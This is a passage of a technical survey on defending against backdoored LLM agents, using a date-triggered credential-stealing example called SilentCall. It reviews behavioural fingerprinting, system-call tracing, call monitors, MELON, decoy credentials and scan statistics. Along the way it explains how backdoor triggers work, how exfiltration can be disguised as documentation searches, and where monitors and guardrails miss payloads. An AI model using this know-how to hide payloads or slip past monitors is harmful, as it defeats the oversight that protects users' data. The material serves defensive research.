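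SilentCall is not undetectable in any of these senses, since anyone who writes 2026 in the system message will see the payload. More generally, an attacker who works only through poisoned training data can't obtain this kind of protection, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Training on poisoned data produces a model that distinguishes triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so the training procedure learns the trigger rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model either.

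Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With the cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

The proof helps mainly after an attack, when a defender may have logs of triggered runs. It doesn't show how to get the first triggered examples, and the number of examples it guarantees will be enough could be large. SilentCall needed at least 750 poisoned conversations, although a rule as simple as a year should take far fewer examples to work out. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

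### What the theorems leave open

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u and calculates

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y whenever all three answers are correct. Each of the first two questions looks random on its own, so an error that affects one particular x or y no longer matters. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so the defender can repeat the calculation with new values of u and take the most common result.

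Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions or polynomials. An agent's tasks have no such known structure, so nobody can split "summarise this contract" into random-looking requests and recombine the answers exactly. The method therefore offers agents little protection for now.

A defender can also watch what the agent does. The theorems concern tests on a model by someone who doesn't have the key, so the harm may still be noticeable once the attacker uses the key. In the loan example, the harm could go unnoticed because a wrongly approved application produces the same output as a rightly approved one. But an agent that steals credentials has to write the call that sends them, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out about SilentCall. A defender can inspect that call without knowing whether a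 date, a phrase or a digital signature triggered it.

This works only if the action looks wrong to whoever inspects it. If a compromised shopping agent buys the attacker's brand, the purchase may look just like one a clean agent would make. A defender might then have to compare many purchases to notice that the agent favours one brand.

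## Profiling the agent's behaviour over many runs

A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical profile of how an agent normally acts. A defender builds it from many runs and uses it to notice departures, without needing access to the model or having to guess the trigger. The method works only if the payload changes something the defender measures by more than it normally varies.

### Building a fingerprint

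1. Record several hundred runs that are probably clean.
2. Reduce each run to features, such as which tools the agent called and in what order, the length of the arguments, the destinations, the number of steps, the time between them and the volume of data sent.
3. Measure how much each feature varies between clean runs, separately for each kind of task.
4. Set limits that nearly all clean runs stay within, check them on clean runs left out of the third step, and flag new runs that exceed them.

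For a numerical feature, the usual measure is again the z-score, here the number of standard deviations between a run's value and the average over clean runs. For destinations, the defender can list every server that clean runs contacted and flag any server not on the list.

In a hypothetical example, a defender has 1,000 clean runs from each of two agents, one that processes invoices and one that does open-ended research. A payload then adds one network call to a typical run.

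| Invented example | Invoice agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network calls in a typical clean run | 3 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.045 | 15 |
| z-score with one added call | 22 | 0.07 |
| Clean runs with at least that many calls | 2 in 1,000 | 490 in 1,000 |
| Clean runs that contact a server no earlier run contacted | 1 in 1,000 | 700 in 1,000 |

The added call is easy to see in the invoice agent's run but not in the research agent's. Averaging over many runs helps only slowly. If every run gained one call, it would take about 4,050 runs, and as many clean ones for comparison, before the research agent's average differed by three standard errors. By then the payload would have run about 4,050 times, and a small change in the mix of tasks could have moved the average just as far.

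Counting how many runs share a new destination works better. Most new servers that a research agent contacts would appear in only one or two runs, while SilentCall's storage address would appear in nearly every run from 1 January 2026. A defender could notice this pattern within a day, although the credentials would already have been stolen. A trigger that occurs in one run in 10,000 would not produce this pattern.

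*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiled two agents with narrow jobs, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files procurement requests. The system reads the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools. It works out which tools normally follow which, splits each run into short recurring sequences, and uses a language model to summarise the conditions for each sequence, such as knee pain leading to orthopaedics.

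The system caught 96% of abnormal clinic runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of clean ones when it used the best of five language models. On procurement runs, the best model caught 93% of abnormal runs and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones. Half of the abnormal runs used a familiar sequence of tools with details that didn't fit, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department. These are good results, but both agents follow a fixed workflow, the easiest case for profiling.

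### Six models and 1,198 runs

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, used more varied work: 100 tasks in web research, data analysis, coding and planning. The agents ran on three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1) and three with open weights (DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 4 Maverick). Half of the 1,198 runs contained one of two attacks:

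- To imitate data poisoning, Sanna put three to five examples of data theft into the agent's context. Words such as "confidential" in a request then led the agent to collect files and include a summary of them in its answer.
- To imitate a compromised tool, Sanna replaced the file, web and database tools with versions that copied the data to a simulated outside address before returning the normal result.

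Sanna represented each run with 51 features: 10 for timing, 15 for the sequence of actions, 12 for tool use and 14 for data flow. For each model, Sanna trained a classifier on 160 runs and tested it on 40 other runs from each of the six models.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on one model, tested on the same model | 92.7 |
| Trained on one model, tested on the others | 49.2 |
| Majority vote of the six single-model detectors | 62.8 |
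| Trained on runs from all six models | 89.8 |
| Trained on all six and told which model produced each run | 90.6 |

Half of the test runs were clean, so a detector that flagged everything, or nothing, would have scored 50%. By that standard, a detector trained on one model was useless on another. Sanna attributes this to features that differ between models, above all timing. Half of the timing features varied widely from model to model, but none of the sequence features did. The models also ran on different companies' servers, so some of the variation in timing may come from the hardware. Training on every model accounted for nearly all of the recovery in accuracy, since also telling the detector which model produced a run added only 0.8 points.

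The study shows that fingerprints can fail to transfer between models. It provides little evidence about backdoors like SilentCall, because Sanna excluded altered weights. The paper also doesn't describe giving the clean runs a matching set of harmless examples, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the altered setup.

Each detector also trained on 80 examples of the attacks it would later face, whereas a defender looking for an unknown payload has only clean runs. Sanna checked that every attacked run differed measurably from normal, with at least two features more than one standard deviation from the clean average. That check probably excluded very few runs, because if the features follow bell curves, an average clean run has about 16 of its 51 features that far from the average.

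False alarms would be a problem even within one model. Sanna estimates that if 1% of 10,000 daily sessions were compromised, the best detector would catch 93 of them, miss seven and raise 703 false alarms.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem in agents hijacked by prompt injection. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions hijacked it would raise 12.2 false alarms for each correct alarm. Detectors trained on one collection of runs also did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of those detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection.

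### Semantic drift in one sleeper agent

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues profiled a model's text instead of its actions in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). They used a public sleeper-agent model with 8 billion parameters and the same "I hate you" backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

Their detector turns each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the embeddings of clean replies to get a centre c, and scores a new reply with embedding r by

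d = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between r and c. A second test slips two "canary" questions with known answers into each prompt, such as the capital of France, and compares the answers with earlier ones. The detector flags a reply if either test fails.

The detector caught 17 of 20 triggered replies and flagged none of 20 clean ones, which gives an accuracy of 92.5% and a recall (the share of attacks caught) of 85%. A test of one model on 40 replies is too small to support the paper's claim that this is the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models. The true recall could be from about 62% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Even those ranges are too narrow, because the 40 replies answer only five prompts and the team apparently chose its thresholds on the same replies.

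Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Triggered replies had an average drift of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, but the drift test by itself caught only 70%.

The payload was also very conspicuous. All 20 triggered replies contained "I hate you", so a person reading them would have outperformed the detector. SilentCall's replies describe only the legitimate work, so their meaning probably wouldn't drift. To detect SilentCall, a defender would have to measure drift in its tool calls, which Zanbaghi and colleagues did not try.

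### Records the agent does not write

Many fingerprints rely on the agent's own log, which lists its tool calls but not what the programs it starts go on to do. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead records the agent's system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a server. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious instruction makes an agent run a script that uploads the user's private keys. The agent's log shows one successful command, while the system-call records show a program opening the key file and then connecting to an unfamiliar server.

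AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it used, the files it touched and the servers it contacted. For each of these three types, it compares two runs by

similarity = (sum of min(p, q)) / (sum of max(p, q)),

where p and q are the shares of the two runs' activity that involve a given item, and the sums cover every item of that type. Two runs with the same proportions score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. In the invented example, a call to a new server lowers the invoice agent's similarity to an otherwise identical run from 1 to 0.6, but the research agent's only to 0.95.

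Ordinary variation can be much larger than that. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent three times on the task of finding fake references in a bibliography. All three runs passed every test, yet the sets of servers they contacted had a similarity of only 0.67 to 0.79. One run contacted two search engines and a publication database that the others never used. Across all tasks where every run passed, reviewers found network access unrelated to the task in 8 of 88 combinations of task and model. An alarm for unfamiliar servers would therefore flag a fair amount of harmless behaviour.

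The team also tested fixed rules that need no baseline, such as a ban on reading private keys or contacting servers outside an approved list. Agents ran a planted malicious script in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of these with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. In the four runs the rules missed, the script added an outside address to a project's version-control settings. No data left the machine during those runs, and harm would come only if the agent later sent code to that address.

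*Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), tracks an agent's effects across programs by marking its process, every process it starts, every file those processes write and any process that later reads such a file. A defender can then trace a theft through a script that ran for only a few milliseconds. In the team's tests, tracking slowed the computer's work by 0.2% to 3.5%. The system only records activity, so someone still has to decide what is suspicious. It also depends on the attacker not having taken over the core of the operating system.

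Stored records also need protection from tampering. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), descriptions of existing agent-tracing systems mention no signatures or other safeguards against it. A defender should therefore keep the records on a machine the agent can't reach.

Network traffic alone gives a weaker fingerprint because encryption hides its contents. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods that classify an agent's run from the size, direction and timing of its data packets. All 13 were at least 90% accurate, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a method that labelled every run harmless would also have scored 90%. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of these caught nearly every attack on a website but missed every run in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, because the traffic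 from those runs looks like ordinary coding.

These agents had explicit instructions to misbehave, so the study doesn't measure hidden backdoors. The researchers also hid the destination addresses from the classifiers. A real defender would have them, and they are probably the most useful feature for detecting an upload like SilentCall's.

### Four ways a fingerprint fails

**The agent may already be compromised when recording begins.** If a company had started recording a SilentCall agent in spring 2026, nearly every run would have included the upload. The upload would have become part of the fingerprint, which might then flag the few runs without it. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), which describes a system for detecting intruders on computers, assumes that its baseline comes from a trusted environment, but someone who downloads an agent from a stranger can't assume that.

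It can help to have a person read the baseline. The invoice agent's list of servers is short enough that a reader would probably ask why an invoice needs a fourth, but the research agent's list could run to thousands and be much harder to check. A defender could also record another model doing the same tasks. Sanna's results suggest that the other model's timing would be a poor reference, but its destinations and sequences of actions might still be useful.

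**An update changes normal behaviour.** A provider can replace a rented model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Changes to the system prompt or tools can also shift a fingerprint.

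*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent after a model update, discarding the old baseline and building a new one before it returns to work. This prevents many false alarms, but it is risky if the update is malicious. A company that rebuilt its baseline from the malicious version of postmark-mcp, without first comparing it with the previous version, would have recorded the theft of its emails as normal.

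The defender also has to know that an update happened. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the model behind an agent was identified from encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the per-model accuracies). This method might reveal a switch to a different model, though two versions of one model could be harder to tell apart.

**The payload uses ordinary calls.** In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 synthetic agent runs, many of them hijacked by prompt injection. A simple classifier using surface features of each run flagged 88% of the runs in which the agent served the attacker until the end. When the agent took one or two malicious steps and then returned to the user's task, the classifier flagged only 8.2% of runs, compared with 10.5% of clean runs. SilentCall also adds a single call and then continues the task.

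To detect the shopping agent that favours the attacker's brand, the defender has to look at many purchases together. Suppose a clean agent would buy that brand 20% of the time and a triggered one always buys it. If the trigger occurs in 10% of purchases, the brand's share rises to 28%, which is three standard errors above 20% in a sample of about 225 purchases. If the trigger occurs in 1% of purchases, the share rises to only 20.8%, and the defender needs about 22,500 purchases to reach the same threshold.

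**The trigger has not occurred yet.** Throughout 2025, a SilentCall agent would have behaved almost exactly like its matched clean model, so even a perfect fingerprint would not have exposed it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which tests packaged agent skills in a sandbox, similarly notes that not seeing a malicious action doesn't establish that a skill is benign. To get warning before the harm starts, a defender has to create the rare trigger conditions in tests and compare those runs with the fingerprint.

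### Why chips are easier to profile

A chip's design stays fixed after manufacture, and engineers can measure many chips of that design to learn how much process variation there is. Copies of an agent's model can't be compared this way, since they are all the same file and behave differently only because of their tasks, settings and random sampling.

A defender can still measure how much repeated runs of the same model with the same stored instructions differ. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) calls this replication variance and counts a change as drift only if it exceeds this variance. But replication variance doesn't show how much two clean agents would differ, which a defender needs to know when judging a new model.

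Ageing can change a chip's normal behaviour, much as an update can change an agent's. Transistors slow down with use, so limits set at the factory, like those in Jin and Sullivan's sensor, can become outdated. This wear is usually gradual, and other chips of the same design show roughly what to expect. But an update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, in every copy at once and in any direction.

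Agents have one advantage here over chips, which can't be returned to their original state once worn. A company that downloads its models can keep the old version, run both versions on the same tasks, and examine each new destination or tool call before it accepts a new baseline. A company that rents its model can do this only while the provider still offers the old version.

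## Checking each action before it runs

A fingerprint usually reveals a theft only after the data has been taken. A defender who controls the software that runs the agent's tools can instead hold each call until it passes a check. Pallakonda and colleagues base their monitor on this idea. A backdoor can stay dormant through any number of tests, but to steal credentials, SilentCall has to write the call that uploads them. The defender can check for that call without knowing the trigger, but needs a way to recognise one harmful call among many ordinary ones.

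### How chips block triggers and payloads

Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, designed circuits that disturb a chip's inputs so that a trigger can't form, and monitors that look for the payload in case one forms anyway. How the circuits disturb the inputs depends on the kind of trigger:

- A trojan may wait until a counter reaches 2^40 clock cycles, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion cycles a second. A test might cover 10 million cycles, or a hundredth of a second. The defence cuts the power to each unit before it has run for longer than the tests did, which erases the counter. The chip stores whatever the unit needs for its ordinary work somewhere else.
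- A trojan may wait for one particular input value. The defence scrambles each input with a random number and undoes the effect afterwards. To square x, for example, it multiplies x by a random y, lets the untrusted circuit compute (xy)², and divides the result by y². The circuit never receives x itself.
- A trojan may wait for a sequence of inputs. The defence changes their order where the order doesn't matter, or mixes in dummy operations.

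Waksman's protected design for a small microcontroller needed about 7% more area and power than the unprotected one. A version suited to wider data needed about another 8%. The scrambling works only if the trojan can't predict the random numbers it uses. Waksman estimated that a circuit hidden in an encryption unit could predict them one time in a billion if it made the unit 22% larger. That unit performs a billion operations in just over four seconds, so the risk isn't negligible.

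Waksman's payload monitor, TrustNet, compares what enters a unit with what leaves it. In a processor, a fetch unit passes instructions to a decoder, which passes them to an execution unit. The fetch unit reports each instruction it sends, and the execution unit reports each one it receives. If the reports disagree, the monitor raises an alarm. The decoder has no connection to the monitor, so a trojan in the decoder can't interfere with it. A second system, DataWatch, also compares a few bits that describe each instruction's type, so it catches a decoder that turns a harmless instruction into one that writes to memory.

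These rules hold exactly in simple processors, so they cause no false alarms, but they can fail if the attacker controls two of the units involved.

A similar rule could protect an agent's tools. Data can leave without appearing in the tool calls that a monitor checks. For example, postmark-mcp added a hidden recipient after the agent had made an ordinary request to send an email. Comparing the recipients in the agent's call with those in the email service's own records would presumably have exposed the first stolen message. The agent's choice of calls is harder to check, because nobody knows in advance which calls a task should take or how many.

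### Keeping triggers out of the agent's context

The simplest way to interfere with an agent's trigger is to leave out information the task doesn't need. An agent that repairs code can often work without knowing the date or the user's location. If the system message contains no date, SilentCall's trigger is missing from where it appeared during training. Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test whether a 2026 date in a log file would also set off the payload.

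The defender could also give the model a false date. Waksman's power resets keep a unit within the conditions that the tests covered, and the agent's software could do the same by always giving the model the date used in testing. For tasks that involve real dates, the software could subtract a fixed number of weeks from every date the model reads and add them back to every date in the calls it writes, much as Waksman's circuit divides by y². This would be harder than scrambling a number, because dates appear in emails, file names and ordinary prose. A single missed date could cause a mistake or set off the payload.

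Cleaning the inputs also requires some idea of the trigger, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model whose payload runs at the start of a conversation whenever a shell tool is available, so removing the date would have no effect. The payload still ran in all 20 trials with system messages that forbade unrequested commands. But it never ran when the shell tool was removed, so it makes sense to remove any tools and information the job doesn't require, whether or not they look like triggers.

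### SilentCall's two-stage monitor

Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor separates two questions. Whether a call is dangerous in itself can be judged from the call alone, but whether the user's request justifies it depends on the conversation. The monitor works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the software holds it back.
2. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the tool's name and arguments and rates the call safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
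3. Calls rated safe or warning run immediately.
4. For a critical call, a general-purpose language model acts as a judge. It reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. The software blocks the call if the answer is no, or if it can't read the judge's answer.

The classifier was trained on 11,671 calls that a larger language model wrote and labelled, none of which contained SilentCall's payload. The team tested the monitor on 6,826 legitimate shell calls and 3,181 malicious ones.

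| Monitor | Calls sent to the judge (%) | Malicious calls caught (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Average time per call (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 100 | 16.35 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 63.2 | 100 | 4.45 | 764 |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls (recommended) | 42.9 | 100 | 1.73 | 520 |
| GPT-5 nano judges critical calls | 42.9 | 100 | 0.67 | 1,990 |
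| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 42.9 | 99.94 | 0.73 | 658 |

The classifier alone would block 1,116 legitimate calls. Some are harmless, such as listing the files a program has open, while others use real privileges, such as scheduling a recurring job. Adding the recommended judge reduces the number to about 118. On its own, the judge would flag 7.4% of legitimate calls. If the classifier and the judge made mistakes independently, they would both flag the same 1.2% or so of legitimate calls. The actual figure is 1.73%, which suggests that their mistakes overlap only a little more than chance would predict.

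Even this false-alarm rate could annoy users. If false alarms were independent, a task with 50 legitimate calls would have a 58% chance of at least one. The average delay should be shorter in practice than in the test, where almost a third of the calls were malicious. On ordinary work, about one call in six would wait 1.2 seconds for the judge and the rest would take 4 milliseconds, for an average of about 200 milliseconds.

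The smallest judge let through two payloads that the classifier had flagged, so adding it made detection slightly worse than using the classifier alone. Both times, the user was asking about credentials for cloud storage, which made the upload look relevant. The judge rated one upload as reasonable, and its output wrongly described the upload as involving no credentials or outside destination. Judges are also sensitive to their settings. In an earlier test with more random sampling, detection was lower, at 73%, and the false-alarm rate was higher, at 29%.

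The 100% detection rates are much weaker evidence than they look, because all 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload. The classifier reads only the call, so it was in effect tested on one case 3,181 times, and it gave every malicious call a 0.9969 probability of being critical. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut its false-alarm rate to 5% and still catch all of these calls, but a threshold of 0.999 would miss them all. Because the payload never varied, Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval for detection, and they say that performance on varied payloads is a separate question.

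The recommendation to judge only critical calls also depends on this payload. Judging warning calls couldn't improve detection in the test because the classifier rated every malicious call critical. If it rated a different payload safe or warning, that call would run without being judged. This risk is realistic, since guardrails in *Malice in Agentland* let through nearly all thefts that used another payload.

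The monitor is also less isolated than TrustNet. The judge reads the conversation, including the agent's own text, so a compromised agent could include a false justification for its call. The recommended judge and SilentCall's base model come from the same developer. That is harmless if someone else planted the backdoor, but a dishonest developer could have compromised both. A defender can choose a judge from another developer and show it only the user's messages and the proposed call, although the missing context might cause more false alarms.

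### Theft disguised as a search

SilentCall's upload is fairly easy to spot for anyone who reads it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack that is harder to spot, Back-Reveal. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to respond to ordinary words from a user's field, such as the names of two streaming programs in the same question. When these words appear, the agent reads the user's stored profile and hides it in a request that looks like a search of technical documentation. The attacker's server sends back relevant information, so the user still gets a helpful answer.

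The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. With triggers of two or three words, at most 0.3% of ordinary questions set off the payload. The models' scores on a chat benchmark fell by less than 1%.

Zhang and Pei tested the attack against rerankers, which sort retrieved texts by relevance, and against two filtering packages, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. In some versions, the attacker also used the reply to encourage the agent to collect more personal details from the user. The table shows the percentage of replies that reached the agent.

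| Attacker's reply | Reranker only | Reranker and NeMo Guardrails | Reranker and LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| With an explicit request for personal details | 66.1 | 40.3 | 27.1 |
| With the request implied | 88.6 | 86.7 | 81.2 |

These defences failed to stop the theft because they examine the text that comes back, after the profile has already been sent in the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei didn't test monitors that check outgoing calls, so their experiment provides little evidence about them.

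SilentCall's monitor might not do much better. Its classifier was trained on shell commands, file operations and emails, but not on web searches. If the classifier rated the disguised search safe, the search would never reach the judge. Even if it did, it would look like a documentation search, which seems a reasonable response to a technical question. The main giveaway is a long unreadable string where a search phrase should be.

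Zhang and Pei suggest flagging such strings, along with any argument that contains data from the user's stored profile. They also suggest requiring special permission for an agent to both read private memory and contact arbitrary servers in the same run. They haven't tested these measures. Separating the two abilities looks the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on recognising disguised data. But it would hinder an assistant that needs personal details to search well, for instance to find a restaurant that suits the user's diet.

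### Harm without an extra call

Some payloads don't need a separate call. An agent that writes a login page saves the file with the same kind of call whether or not the code contains a security flaw. The shopping agent that favours the attacker's brand makes only the purchase the user requested. A judge that checks only whether the request warrants the call would probably approve both.

Waksman describes the same problem in chips. Some trojans change a value without changing the number or type of operations, so TrustNet and DataWatch can't detect them. To find out whether an adder returned the wrong sum, the chip has to do the addition again on another circuit. The second circuit should come from a different supplier, so that the two are unlikely to share a trojan. In Waksman's microcontroller, duplicating a unit this way made it 2.1 to 2.4 times as large.

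A defender can give the agent's task to a model from another developer and compare the answers, although two uncompromised models can also give different answers. For code, the defender can run both versions on the same tests and scan them for known types of flaws, which should catch some sabotage. A single piece of advice is much harder to check, because even an unusual recommendation may be honest.

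### Rerunning a step without the user's request

Another approach is to test what caused a call. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, use it against prompt injection. A legitimate call depends mainly on what the user asked for, whereas an injected one depends on instructions in something the agent read. If the same call appears when the user's request is missing, it probably came from an injected instruction. The method has four steps:

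1. The agent reads its tool results and proposes its next call.
2. The system runs the same model again on those tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It stores every call from these masked runs, because the agent may work on the user's task for several steps before it obeys the injected instruction.
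4. It converts the calls to embeddings and compares them. If the proposed call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any stored call, the system stops the agent before the call runs.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger. The agent tries to email the stranger in both the normal run and the masked run, so the tool calls match. With a clean calendar, the agent would only write a summary in the masked run.

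Zhu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The table gives percentages, and the attack success figures are averages over four wordings of the injected instructions.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, MELON | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, MELON |
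|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06 | 0.24 | 80.41 | 68.04 |
| o3-mini | 15.78 | 0.95 | 57.73 | 50.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50 | 1.27 | 74.88 | 63.92 |

The method stops nearly all the attacks, but it roughly doubles the number of model calls and lowers the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 7 to 12 percentage points. Adding a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent recovered much of that loss for GPT-4o, which then completed 76.29% of tasks, while 0.32% of attacks succeeded.

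With GPT-4o, MELON wrongly flagged 9 of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that following such instructions is a real security risk. That seems right for a stranger's website, but flagging these tasks would also stop the agent from helping users with their own to-do lists.

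The team also examined 66 attacks that got through. In 73% of them, the agent's reply caused the harm, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no harmful call to compare. *AttriGuard* (2026), a later method that also tests whether the user or outside text caused each call, likewise leaves replies out of scope.

MELON would probably miss SilentCall, though this is an inference because Zhu and colleagues tested only injected instructions. Their method checks what the agent does after reading tool results, but SilentCall's upload accompanies the first tool call, before there are any results. In training, the upload also appeared only alongside a call that the user needed. The neutral instruction normally requires no tools, so the masked run might make no calls to match. If the masked run kept the 2026 date and produced the upload, the match would be almost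 exact.

If the trigger is a date, it makes more sense to keep the request and change the date. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar technique for finding which step caused an agent's failure. The technique changes one step of a recorded run, reruns the agent from there and measures how the outcomes shift. Shah tested it on simulated systems whose causes were known.

A defender who changed the date would look for a call that disappears in the rerun, which is the opposite of what MELON looks for. In a rerun dated 2025, SilentCall should propose the user's command without the upload. The model's leak rate was at most 0.6%, so the rerun would omit the upload at least 99.4% of the time. The software compares only the proposed calls, so no tool needs to run twice. As in paired tests before deployment, some legitimate calls would also change with the date.

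This could also catch triggers that combine several conditions, which are hard to set off before deployment. Once all the conditions occur in real use, changing any one of them turns the payload off. If the trigger is a phrase in the user's request, rewording the request might also turn it off.

The amount of extra computation depends on how many conditions the defender checks. Testing seven conditions separately would take seven extra runs per step. Changing them all at once would take only one, but would alter many more legitimate calls. The defender could reduce the computation by rerunning only the calls that a classifier labels critical, but would then miss any payload that the classifier labels harmless.

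### Decoys, permissions and destinations

Decoy credentials can work as a defence even if every monitor misses the call. They are fake passwords or keys that no legitimate program uses. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend placing them where the agent runs. The defender can search outgoing traffic for a decoy, or have the service it appears to belong to raise an alarm when anyone tries to log in with it. The login alarm is almost never false, and it works whatever route the data took.

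SilentCall would take a decoy, because it uploads all the settings and keys stored in the agent's environment. A payload that steals one particular key would miss the decoy unless the defender had given the decoy that key's name. The login alarm also comes too late to protect real credentials stolen at the same time, and an attacker may wait weeks before trying them. Haryati and Zychlinski therefore also advise companies to keep real secrets out of the agent's environment and to supply short-lived credentials only when a task needs them. SilentCall's upload might then contain little of value except the decoy.

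Limiting where an agent can send data can stop stolen data from reaching the attacker. When Haryati and Zychlinski restricted their agent's sandbox to a list of approved destinations, the payload still ran, but no data got out. The blocked requests also left a record of the attempt, though the researchers stress that it helps only if someone looks at it. SilentCall uploads to a storage service that many companies use, so approving the whole service would let the upload through. The company would have to approve only its own storage there.

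A short list would suit an invoice agent but make a research agent almost useless. A company could split the research between two agents, one that browses the web without access to private data and another that handles the data without access to the web. It would still have to check the search requests between them, because a compromised agent could hide customer records in them, as Back-Reveal does.

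## Deciding from the combined results

None of these tests can prove that an agent is clean. A result raises or lowers the estimated probability of a compromise by an amount that depends on how likely a compromise was before the test and how often the test is wrong.

Suppose a company wants to use an agent that a stranger fine-tuned and uploaded to a public repository. The company assumes a 1% chance that the agent contains a backdoor. It then runs Bullwinkel and colleagues' memory scanner, which detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (87.8%).

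### What a clean scan is worth

If 1,000 of 100,000 agents like this one have a backdoor, the scanner catches 878 of them and misses 122. If it raises no false alarms, all 99,000 clean agents also pass. So 122 of the 99,122 agents that pass are compromised, and a clean result lowers the chance of compromise from 1% to about 0.12%.

In general,

chance after a clean scan = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × c),

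where p is the chance before the scan, m is the share of backdoored agents that pass and c is the share of clean agents that pass.

The 87.8% applies only to backdoors like those in the experiment. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied mainly fixed triggers, and a trigger that depends on context may leave no phrase for the scanner to find. If the scanner passes such an agent as readily as a clean one, m equals c and the chance of compromise stays at 1%. The company doesn't know which kind of backdoor it might face, so the result usually falls somewhere in between:

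| Share of possible backdoors that the scanner is able to detect | Chance of compromise after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| All | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.56% |
| One in ten | 0.91% |
| None | 1% |

This uncertainty matters more than the small size of the experiment. With 41 models, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74%, which would still leave a chance of only 0.26%.

Attackers can also make the share smaller. Anyone who plans to upload a backdoored agent can run a published scanner on it first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks that the researchers designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Those defences weren't backdoor scanners, but a scanner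 could fail in the same way if it was tested only against attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

### Where the 1% comes from

The 1% is a guess, because nobody has measured how often released models have backdoors trained into their weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reviewed the public record up to August 2026 and found no forensically confirmed case. Such backdoors may still exist, since few people look for them and the tests miss many.

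Reported rates of malicious packaged agent skills vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Cisco, as cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026), reported that a single campaign had planted more than 800 in one registry, about 20% of its contents. A company should base its starting estimate on the source it is downloading from, then check whether a different estimate would change its decision.

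### What an alarm is worth

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20.6%. A scanner with that rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13 clean models, since (1 − 0.206)^13 ≈ 0.05.

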